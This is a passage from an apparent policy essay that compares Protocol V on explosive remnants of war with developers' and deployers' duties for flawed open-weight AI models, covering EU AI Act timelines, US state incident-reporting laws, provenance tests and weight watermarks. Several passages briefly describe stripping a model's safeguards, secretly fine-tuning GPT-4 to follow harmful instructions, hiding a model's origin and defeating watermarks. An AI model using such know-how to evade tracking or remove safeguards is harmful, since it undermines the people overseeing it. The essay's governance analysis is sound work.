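
It is also harder to say who controls the affected area. A shell lies in one place, usually on one state's territory, while copies of a model may sit on thousands of private machines in dozens of countries. Casper and colleagues note that even researchers struggle to track how such models spread.

Finally, AI misuse requires somebody to choose it, whereas an unexploded bomb can kill a child who touches it when nobody at the scene means any harm. 10a Labs classified a quarter of 1,643 applications built on models without safeguards as explicitly malicious, and judged that the rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The user's choice reduces the developer's share of the blame, though perhaps not by much if the misuse was easy to foresee. Accidental flaws can do harm without anyone choosing it, so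 the patient who gets the wrong advice from the clinic's chatbot is in much the same position as the child.

### An unexploded drone with an AI model inside

Suppose an army launches an explosive drone that uses an AI model to find its target, and the drone lands in a field without exploding. Article 2 of Protocol V covers the drone as a munition that contains explosives and failed to explode, and it covers the software only as part of the drone. A clearance team that destroys the drone also destroys its copy of the model, but the protocol does not require anyone to correct the same model in the army's other drones. If the drone had carried a camera instead of explosives, the protocol would not cover it.

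The software could still matter to the clearance team, because the method for safe disposal might depend on whether the guidance system can still set off the warhead. The treaty's voluntary annex recommends giving clearance organisations that method.

A harder case is a drone that aborts its attack because its model cannot identify the target with enough certainty, and then lands with a live warhead. The army could argue that the drone is not unexploded ordnance, because it worked as designed and so did not fail to explode when it should have. It is not abandoned ordnance either, because the army used it. It is better classed as unexploded ordnance, since the army launched it as a weapon and it now poses the danger that the treaty exists to reduce, though the treaty's wording leaves room for dispute.

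Released models raise a similar problem when a developer denies that some behaviour is a flaw. A workable definition would cover any copy or derivative still in use or distribution that has a harmful defect or an undiscovered dangerous ability dating from its release. It should not matter whether the developer intended the behaviour. Variants made for abuse need separate rules, because there is nothing in them to repair.

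### Systems already on the market

Any new duty also needs a starting date. Protocol V largely exempts munitions already on a state's territory when the treaty took effect there. Article 111 of the European Union's AI Act sets a partly similar rule for systems already on the market.

The rule is most generous to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The original wording, reproduced in *Article 111, EU AI Act*, applied the Act to high-risk systems sold or put into service before 2 August 2026 only if their design changed significantly after that date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the cut-off is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products.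 A provider that lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling others of the same type without additional obligations, as long as the design does not change.

This exemption is broader than the one in Protocol V. A shell fired after the treaty takes effect is covered even if its design is fifty years old, but a new copy of an old AI system can remain exempt. A company could put a hiring system on the market in November 2027 and sell the same version for years. The rule may also discourage repairs, because a significant redesign would bring the system under the full requirements, though small corrections probably would not.

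The Act is stricter about some other older systems. Providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the original text gave high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video and were on the market before 2 August 2026 have had to mark their output as AI-generated since 2 December 2026. A ban on AI systems for making non-consensual sexual deepfakes took effect the same day, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban covers use as well as sale, so a system's age should be no defence. Protocol V sets no such later deadline for older munitions.

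## Who is in control after release, and who owes what

Protocol V makes the party that controls the land responsible for clearing explosive remnants of war. A party that used the explosives but does not control the land must help "where feasible". Under Article 3(1), this help can be technical advice, money, equipment or people, given directly or through a third party that both sides accept, such as the United Nations. A third party is useful when recent enemies refuse to deal with each other.

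A similar rule for AI would require whoever runs a copy of a flawed model to repair it or switch it off, and require the developer to help. But it is not obvious why a developer should owe anything for copies it can no longer reach. Governments argued over much the same question when negotiating Article 3(1).

### How states divided the work

The Red Cross had wanted the users of munitions to be responsible for clearance. But according to Maresca, early drafts of the article required each party to clear only the land it controlled, and "to cooperate" over land that the other side held.

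Many delegations considered this weak and ambiguous. The ICRC pointed out that the 1996 protocol on mines already required more, and predicted that the hostilities and each side's complaints that the other was not cooperating would probably lead to nobody acting. Other delegations thought the affected state had to keep the main responsibility and it was unrealistic to expect more than cooperation from the parties.

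The final wording, based on a late proposal from the United States, helped reconcile the two camps. The party in control still does the physical work, but the using party has a duty to assist, not just to cooperate.

The words "where feasible" were part of the compromise. Maresca writes that negotiators wanted such phrases to allow for insecure areas and for former enemies with little goodwill, not as loopholes, but he warns that abuse of them could undermine the treaty. The party that used the weapons can largely judge for itself what is feasible. Under Article 8, an affected state can press for more by asking the United Nations for help. The Secretary-General may then assess the situation and recommend what assistance the responsible parties should give, but they do not have to follow the recommendation.

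### Why a developer might still owe something

The argument for a lasting developer duty is that the developer created the hazard, could foresee that flaws would come to light late, chose to give up control, and knows the model best.

The developer should answer for flaws it released, and much less for flaws that others added. If the weights confused two drugs at release, the developer caused that flaw by training them. Two points narrow this duty without removing it. One is that a model only generates outputs, and any harm depends on what other people connect it to. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that can write a database command, which runs only if the permissions other people have set allow it. The other is that a modifier may have introduced the flaw by further training. But a chatbot that gives patients wrong advice about medicines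 needs no special permissions to hurt them, and if the original weights make the same mistake, the modifier probably did not cause it.

Foresight is harder to establish. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, think it unlikely that a developer could predict the risks of every possible modification. But a developer can expect someone to find a flaw without knowing which one, and with a large general-purpose model someone almost certainly will. It can prepare by keeping staff who receive reports and issue corrections. Williams and colleagues also note that developers disclaim liability for other people's modifications, which suggests that developers already expect some trouble.

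Developers also choose whether to give up control. Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings and published the weights only later, according to Tse and colleagues. Supporters of open release can reply that many users want a model that no company can switch off, and that an endless duty would push developers to keep their weights private. They can also argue that developers cannot owe what they are unable to do, and that they have no way to reach copies on other people's machines.

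An army that has left a territory cannot clear it either, which is why Protocol V calls for assistance from it instead. A developer can still investigate a reported fault, explain it and publish corrected weights years after losing track of the copies. Whether a duty to do this would deter open releases depends on the cost. Answering questions about a model costs little compared with training it, but correcting the weights may cost far more than a volunteer project can afford. Limiting the duty to what is feasible could take account of that.

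The developer knows what text the model learned from, which tests it failed and which attempted fixes did not work. Much of this is impossible to work out from the weights. But the developer may know nothing about how a clinic uses the model, and what it does know may be lost when its engineers leave. The developer therefore has reason to share its knowledge early and in writing, and to leave decisions about a particular clinic to people who know the clinic.

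The four premises support a duty for the developer to provide information and corrections for flaws it released, for as long as people use the model and the developer can still help. They do not make the developer responsible for everything people do with the weights.

### Responsibility according to control

Buytaert, who founded Drupal, a free program for building websites, thinks responsibility for harm should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. He describes himself as firmly in favour of open weights, and he rejects the idea that the decision to release a model is the only one that counts.

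A company that hosts its own model makes most of the following choices itself, while an open release divides them among several organisations. The developer controls training, testing, documentation and the decision to release. The hosting platform controls what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on the files and who can access the model. The people who build a product decide what data and tools it can reach, which actions need human approval and what the system logs. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Several of these parties may share responsibility for one incident, because each had a different opportunity to prevent it.

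Buytaert would have governments regulate each of these points separately, as they do with driving. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The comparison works well for misuse, but it gives less support to a developer who wants no responsibility after release, because carmakers must also deal with defects discovered years after the sale.

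Buytaert's own experience with Drupal supports the same conclusion. Anyone can copy its code, and the project is not responsible for fraudulent websites built with it. But when someone privately reports a security hole, Drupal's security team keeps it confidential while a fix is prepared, then publishes an advisory telling site owners to upgrade. The team does this for websites it does not control. His principle would explain this, because the project still controls whether a fix exists. A model developer is in the same position as long as it can retrain the model, so his view also allows for some duties after release.

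The two views differ over a developer that has stopped supporting its model. If responsibility depended only on control, a company could escape it by disbanding the team that makes corrections. Buytaert accepts that control is not all that matters, but he does not discuss this case. The argument from choice is more convincing here, because deliberately giving up the ability to help is a poor excuse for not helping.

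Control also does little to prevent harm if whoever has it doesn't know about the flaw. A clinic can switch off its chatbot at any time, but it has no reason to until somebody tells it about the problem.

### Whoever runs the model acts, and the developer helps

Under a mixed view that follows the division in Article 3(1), the organisation that runs a copy of the system must update it, restrict it or switch it off, because nobody else can. The developer owes that organisation the information and corrections it needs to do so.

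Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* comes close to this position. It grew out of an April 2024 workshop held with GitHub for experts from industry, universities and civil society. It lists 15 measures and names the main actors for each, sometimes with others in support. It says, for example, that developers should publish guidance for people who build on their models, while modifiers and application builders should add safeguards suited to their own uses. It also says developers and hosting platforms should have policies for retiring a model.

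When several parties share the work, each may leave it to the others. Partnership on AI acknowledges that sometimes no one takes responsibility, and its own list has this weakness. Eight of the listed measures have a single main actor, but all five measures for detecting and responding to harm have two or three. For instance, developers, platforms and application builders are all supposed to run incident-reporting channels, and a patient might not know which of them to contact.

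Protocol V reduces this problem by making the party that controls the land responsible for clearing it, whether or not it receives help. A mixed rule for AI would need the same default, so that a clinic could not use the developer's failure to respond as an excuse to keep running a dangerous chatbot.

This may seem hard on the clinic, which did not create the flaw and may have no engineers. A poor country with another army's bombs in its fields has the same complaint with more reason, because it did not choose to have the bombs and clearing them may take decades. The clinic chose to use the chatbot and can switch it off in minutes, but replacing it is harder, and the clinic may need help with that.

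### Roles under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines several of these roles. The "provider" of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, even free of charge. This applies wherever the provider is based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the Act as amended in July 2026, still contains this rule.

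Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository is the model's provider. A company that builds the model into a product may be the provider of that product, which the Act calls an AI system, and would then have separate duties. In the clinic example, the developer would be the model's provider, the software firm would probably be the chatbot's provider, and the clinic would be the deployer.

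A developer can avoid being its model's provider by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. It would take on a developer's duties without knowing as much as the developer about how the model was made.

Most modifiers do not become providers. In the European Commission's view, a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models). Tse and colleagues still described the rule this way in 2026. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original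 model's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one without.

One-third is a very high threshold. The computation used to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights times the number of training examples. Further training usually leaves the number of weights unchanged, so the modifier would need about a third as many examples as the developer used. If the developer trained on 15 trillion words, the software firm would need about five trillion words of clinic correspondence. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify, but it expects the number to grow as modifiers use more computation and says its approach may change.

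A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the obligations for such models, because the Commission thinks the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk.

The amount of computation used in a modification is a poor guide to its danger. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving models after their initial training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and further training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. A modifier could therefore make a model much more dangerous and stay far below the one-third threshold. The broader test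 of significant change might still apply, but a modifier who relied on the numerical threshold would not expect it to apply.

The Act now also requires something like the assistance that a using party owes under Protocol V. According to Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, the 2026 amendments require an upstream provider to tell a new provider further down the chain about known limitations and ways the technology fails, and to give it targeted technical access, including for testing. These duties are more specific than "where feasible", but they benefit the new provider and not a clinic that merely uses the product.

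Unlike the parties to Protocol V, the EU can also enforce its rules. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can order corrective measures and impose fines, Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Companies that build on a model can complain to the office if the developer's technical documentation is inadequate.

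### Rules for people who modify models

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford consider three ways to deal with risky modifications. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, require developers to guard against the modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and the existing law on compensation for harm.

Regulating modifiers directly would let an authority intervene against a dangerous one, but there are too many to supervise closely. Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models when the article was written, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Small firms might leave the market or ignore the rules. Regulating developers would involve far fewer organisations, but Williams and colleagues accept that many of the possible obligations would be impractical for open-weight models. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do training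 that the rules forbade it to do itself. Voluntary guidance is the easiest of these options to introduce, but organisations can ignore it more easily than regulation.

They recommend issuing guidance first. Governments that regulate developers should also require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Rules for modifiers could follow if there is enough evidence of harm. At the time, they found surprisingly few verifiable examples, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm. Other researchers have counted thousands of deepfake variants on Civitai, which suggests that harm is more common than the proven cases indicate.

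Their proposed rules would apply only to modifications of models that were already regulated. A modifier would have duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include:

- an explicit warning from the developer;
- a large improvement at tasks used in high-risk fields;
- the use of a substantial amount of computation.

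The modifier would have to register with an authority and describe the model, the changes and their purpose. The modifier would also have to show that the changes did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level, or that it had taken effective measures against the risk.

This is a better test than the threshold of one-third of the computation, because it would cover someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from a regulated model using little computation. It would usually spare the software firm whose Portuguese letters accidentally weakened the safeguards. That seems fair to the firm, but it leaves patients exposed unless somebody tells the firm to check. A warning from the developer would explain the danger and give the firm a "reason to believe" that it had to act.

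### An outdated model in a hospital

Suppose a hospital runs a two-year-old open-weight model on its own servers, and the developer has since published a correction for a dangerous flaw. On the view that developers have a lasting duty, this developer has done most of what it can to meet it. If whoever controls a system is responsible for it, the hospital is to blame for keeping the old version, provided it knew about the correction.

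If the hospital knew but could not install the new version, the mixed view gives the most useful answer. Under that view, the hospital must stop using the model for the affected task, and it can ask the developer for technical help. If the developer no longer exists, the hospital has to manage alone, as a country does when the army that left munitions on its land has dissolved.

A hospital in the EU might not get much help from its regulator either. National authorities are responsible for much of the enforcement against companies that supply or use high-risk systems. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

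### An anonymous modifier

If an anonymous user removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and posts the result, that user bears most of the blame on any of the three views, but no authority can make an unknown person register or repair anything. The AI Act may not apply, because stripping safeguards takes far less than a third of the original computation and a hobbyist's upload may not count as a commercial activity. Similarly, Protocol V's duties cover armed groups as well as states, but Maresca expected armed groups' compliance to be a major challenge.

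The mixed view works poorly here because it depends on the people who run the model wanting to fix it, and they chose the variant because it has no safeguards. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for such modifications as unsettled.

A partial solution could follow Article 8 of Protocol V, which requires every party "in a position to do so" to help with clearance, whether or not it fired any of the munitions. A hosting platform would have to remove the variant even though it was not at fault, and the developer would help it recognise copies. This could help considerably if a few people make most of the variants, as the 10a Labs count of repackaged copies suggests, but it would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

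### A withdrawn model that someone uploads again

After a developer withdraws a model because of a flaw, someone who kept a copy may upload it to another site. This person did not create the flaw and may not run the model, so the mixed view barely covers them. Buytaert's principle fits better, because uploading the model was a new choice that made more copies available. How much blame they deserve depends on whether they knew why the developer withdrew it.

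If someone re-uploads a model that its developer has tried to withdraw, the AI Act probably does not treat that person as a provider. The Act defines placing a model on the market as making it available there for the first time, which the original developer has already done. The developer therefore remains the provider, and the uploader has none of a provider's duties. Protocol V needed no rule about putting hazards back, because a shell cannot be reused once it is destroyed.

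The new host can do the most. According to Partnership on AI, a platform can suspend an account or make a model harder to find, which works better against registered users who upload models than against people who download them. But the host must first recognise the files and learn why the developer withdrew them. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on a model's use do not reliably carry over to uploaded derivatives, and a safety warning could be lost in the same way.

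### A hosted model

The three views largely agree about hosted models. The developer made the model, controls it and runs it, so it should correct any flaw. A company that builds a product on the model still decides what data and tools the product can use. If the developer also supplies the product, the EU's AI Office alone supervises it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Responsibility is less clear when customers further train a hosted model on the developer's servers. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers secretly trained OpenAI's GPT-4 this way to follow harmful instructions. In such cases the customer chooses the training data, but the developer keeps control of the weights. The Commission decides case by case who counts as the modifier, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier,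 it is responsible for a change that its customer designed and may have hidden from it. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, however, it can remove the altered version itself.

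## Recording releases and tracking copies

A clinic cannot switch off a flawed model if it does not know it has one. Few states have reported fully on Protocol V's duty to keep records. An AI version of that duty would have to cover what a developer released, where the copies went and what harm followed, and no single organisation can know all of this.

### Who can know what

The developer is best placed to write a release record listing the exact files, the date, the training data, the test results and the known faults. The record should include a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one digit of the file produces a different code, so a hospital can hash its own copy to check whether it has the faulty version. But a hash identifies only exact copies. The software firm that retrained the model on clinic letters has different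 files, so it needs its own release record that names the parent model and version.

Outsiders mostly have to trust what the developer writes. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic "proofs of training", which a developer could use to show that it left out a certain kind of data, without revealing the data it did use. Producing one for a model with billions of weights still takes far too much computation.

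Hosting platforms know the most about where copies went, but even they know little. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. The number of users could be very different, because a company may download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines, while an automated testing system may download the same files every night. The platform also cannot see copies that people pass on privately.

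The deployer is closest to the harm. A clinic that deploys a chatbot receives the complaints and may have a log of what the chatbot wrote, but it may never hear of a patient who took the wrong drug and fell ill at home. The developer of a hosted model can search its own logs for similar errors. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues suggest indirect evidence, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted systems, checks on publicly hosted derivatives, and shared early-warning schemes. Such evidence can reveal a type of misuse without showing which copy was involved.

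The records are useful only if somebody can link them to one another. If the clinic reports a fault in "our appointment assistant" and nobody knows which model it was built on, neither the developer nor other firms that used the same weights will learn of the fault. Every incident report should therefore name the underlying model and version.

### Monitoring duties for high-risk systems in the EU

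Makers of medical devices have long had to collect evidence on how their products behave after sale, a practice known as post-market monitoring. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk AI systems to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. They must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements.

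Some of that data has to come from deployers. Article 26(5), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, requires them to monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the provider where relevant. They must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months is too short for latent harm. If a chatbot confuses two drugs and nobody notices for a year and a half, a deployer that keeps logs for only six months will have deleted the first year of evidence.

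*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and generally within 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

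The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before it tells the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule could delay an urgent repair to a machine, but a software provider can usually save a copy of the faulty version and notify the authorities straight away.

### When the EU duties apply

The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, have made the timetable confusing. They left unchanged the date Article 73 formally took effect, 2 August 2026. But the final text from the Council of the EU postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until the cut-off dates for older systems, in December 2027 and August 2028. The deployers' duties start on the same dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

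Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, so they probably have no practical effect until those dates. Even then, systems already on the market will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The supporting guidance has also been delayed. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft that November. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans, and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the Act covers the first high-risk systems.

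The clinic's chatbot might never come under the main reporting rule. If it only books appointments, it is probably not high-risk. If the software firm sells it to give advice about medicines, it may count as a medical device, and Article 73 then requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights law. Injuries to patients would go through the separate reporting system for medical devices, whose staff may look for a faulty product rather than a faulty model that several products share.

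### Incidents involving the largest models

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a reporting template and said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

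This duty is already enforceable for models released since August 2025. Older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that helps developers show compliance, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Developers that sign it agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, serious cybersecurity breaches within five, deaths within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen. They also agree to update the authorities at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and to file a final report within 60 days after that.

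A developer can report only what it learns about. The Code's suggestions include giving users and modifiers a way to report problems, and watching code repositories, public forums and social media for signs of how people use the model. This is feasible for an open-weight developer, but it will miss a mistake in a private conversation between a patient and a chatbot. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Code acknowledges how difficult it is to monitor misuse after release. The paper interprets the Code as steering open-weight developers towards adding safeguards before release, documenting their models clearly and communicating risks to the people who build on them.

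Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from Article 55. But the Act exempts many models below the systemic-risk level from its main documentation duties if they are released under free and open-source licences. Small firms often choose models of that size because they are cheap to retrain and run. For such a model, there may be nobody with a legal duty to keep a full release record or to report incidents at the model level.

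### Incident reports in California and New York

In the United States, the main reporting duties come from the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that regulate the most powerful models and cover incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and the Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

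California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public can also report incidents, which could help with open-weight models because the first person to notice a problem may have no connection with the developer.

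New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's usual threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week after the portal opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

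| Rule | Who must report | Time limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most urgent cases | Formally in force, but probably without effect until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | In force and enforceable |
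| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

These time limits are stricter than Protocol V's "without delay", but the state laws cover only a few kinds of disaster. In New York, a critical safety incident can be a loss of control over a model, or a theft of its weights, that leads to death or injury. Theft is irrelevant to weights that are free to download. A chatbot confusing two drugs isn't a loss of control, so its developer might have nothing to report even if a patient died.

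New York also exempts the reports from its public records law. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank, and publishing some reports could help attackers. But under Protocol V, the organisations that clear the land can ask for the records, whereas a hospital has no right to see a RAISE report about a model it runs. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help the other states, but hospitals would still depend on a regulator to warn them.

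### How a provenance test works

A developer that discovers a flaw in its model may want to find derivatives whose makers never named that model as their source. It can use a provenance test to look for evidence that one model descends from another.

Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately from scratch end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn from the same text. A derivative's weights usually stay close to its parent's. The tester therefore measures how similar the two models' weights are, and must also work out how similar the weights of two unrelated models could be by chance.

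Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a neat way to do this. The units inside a layer of a model have no natural order, and anyone can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. If two models are unrelated, unit 5 in one should resemble unit 5 in the other no more than it resembles unit 900. The tester shuffles one model's units many times and measures the similarity after each shuffle. If *k* of *m* shuffled versions match the other model at least as well as the original order does, the probability of so close a match by chance (the p-value) is

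p = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *m*).

If none of 999 shuffles matches as well, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The researchers compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone could try to hide a model's origin by shuffling its units before publishing it, so the researchers developed a second test that first works out which units correspond. This test is harder to fool but does not give an exact p-value.

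These tests need the weights, which the clinic's software firm may keep private. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' outputs. It gives two models the same prompts, counts how often both produce the same next word, and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. In trials with more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derivatives. The largest of these models had about 4 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading open-weight models.

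Another method uses the order in which text appeared in a model's training. Models tend to remember text better if it appeared late in training, and a derivative inherits this pattern. Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested more than 40 derivatives this way and found overwhelming evidence of descent in all but six. The method works only if the developer recorded the order, which is a good reason to include it in the release record.

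A positive result shows that two models are related, but it may not show which came first. Both could descend from a third model, and one might have been made before the flaw appeared. Casper and colleagues add that current methods struggle with models merged from several parents, models trained on the outputs of a model with a different architecture, and models whose ancestry someone has deliberately hidden. Related models must still be tested for the flaw, because further training may have removed it.

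### Watermarks in the weights

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by adding a watermark before release. In a simple version, the developer secretly assigns +1 or −1 at random to every weight, then nudges each weight slightly in that direction. To check a suspect model, it multiplies each weight by its secret sign and sums the results. In an unmarked model the positive and negative terms nearly cancel out, but in a marked one every nudge increases the total.

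The mark can be very faint because there are so many weights. Suppose a model has *n* weights of typical size *σ*, and the developer nudges each by *ε*. The nudges contribute *εn* to the total, while chance typically contributes about *σ*√*n*, so the signal exceeds the noise by a factor of

*ε*√*n* / *σ*.

With a billion weights, each nudged by a thousandth of the weights' typical size, the factor is about 32. If later changes erased nine-tenths of the mark, the factor would fall to about 3, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

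Other watermarks are hidden in the model's behaviour. The developer trains the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, and anyone who knows the phrase can check whether a chatbot runs on that model without seeing its weights. Some schemes instead mark the model's text, using the software that picks each word. These are of little use for open-weight models, because people who download the weights can run them with different software.

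Routine changes made for legitimate reasons can also damage a mark. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which watermarks meant to identify a model's output became undetectable after further training, merging, removal of some weights, or quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits so the model can run on cheaper computers). Some marks in the weights are more robust, but training a new model on the old one's outputs can still defeat them. No standard test measures how long watermarks survive realistic combinations of changes, so any single error rate would be misleading.

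A watermark also identifies the release, not the person who downloaded it, because everyone gets the same files. To trace a leak to one customer, the developer would have to mark each copy differently, and customers could then compare their copies to find the marks.

Developers seem to make little use of these tools. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, and for several image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes. None of the reports mentioned provenance methods as a safety measure, though some developers may use them without reporting it. Tse and colleagues think the methods are still worthwhile, because they make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators after an incident.

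### Why an accurate test can be mostly wrong

A test that identifies derivatives of a model well in a laboratory can perform badly across a whole platform, where derivatives of any one model are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 2,000,000 repositories hold derivatives of a flawed model, and a test detects 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other repositories. The test would flag 950 repositories correctly and 19,990 wrongly, so fewer than 5 per cent of its flags would be right.

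If the platform deleted every flagged model, it would remove about 21 unrelated models for each real derivative. Warning every flagged account would do less damage, but people who receive many false warnings soon stop reading them.

The platform could first discard models whose architecture rules out direct descent. If that left 100,000 candidates, including all the derivatives, the test would raise only 990 false alarms and almost half the flags would be right. A stricter threshold would help even more, provided that the test still caught most of the derivatives. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it would wrongly flag only about 20 models across the full 2,000,000 repositories. A method that gives exact p-values suits this task because the platform can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. A person should still check each flag before anyone removes a model.

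The same arithmetic applies to the success rate that Nikolic and colleagues reported. In a search of a whole platform, a much smaller share of the flags would be right, because derivatives would be far less common there than in their trials.

### Maps of Hugging Face and what they leave out

The easiest way to find derivatives is to have their makers declare the parent model, as Hugging Face lets uploaders do. Researchers have used these declarations to draw family trees. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site and found families that varied widely in size and shape. Licences often became more permissive from parent to child, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms. Descriptions tended to become shorter and more standardised, which is another way safety warnings can get lost.

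These maps depend on what uploaders declare. A careless modifier may leave the parent model blank, and someone hiding a model's origin may name the wrong one. Provenance tests could fill some of the gaps. Horwitz and colleagues have reconstructed models' family trees from their weights alone, but Casper and colleagues estimate that doing this for a whole platform would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. Uploaders may also add thousands of new models every day.

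Even a complete map of Hugging Face would omit models on other sites, on company servers and on people's own computers. The clinic's chatbot could be among the missing models, because the software firm sells access to it and has no reason to publish its weights. The number of public derivatives is therefore only a minimum for the total. It is also a poor guide to the number of people at risk, since one private copy in a hospital network may affect more patients than a thousand public copies that nobody runs.

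### Tracking and privacy

Many people run models on their own computers so that nobody can see what they type. A lawyer may be working on a client's files, or a patient may be asking about an illness. A list of downloads reveals much less than a log of conversations, but it can still be sensitive, for example if it links a person's name to a model for HIV counselling. The platform could leak the list or have to give it to the police.

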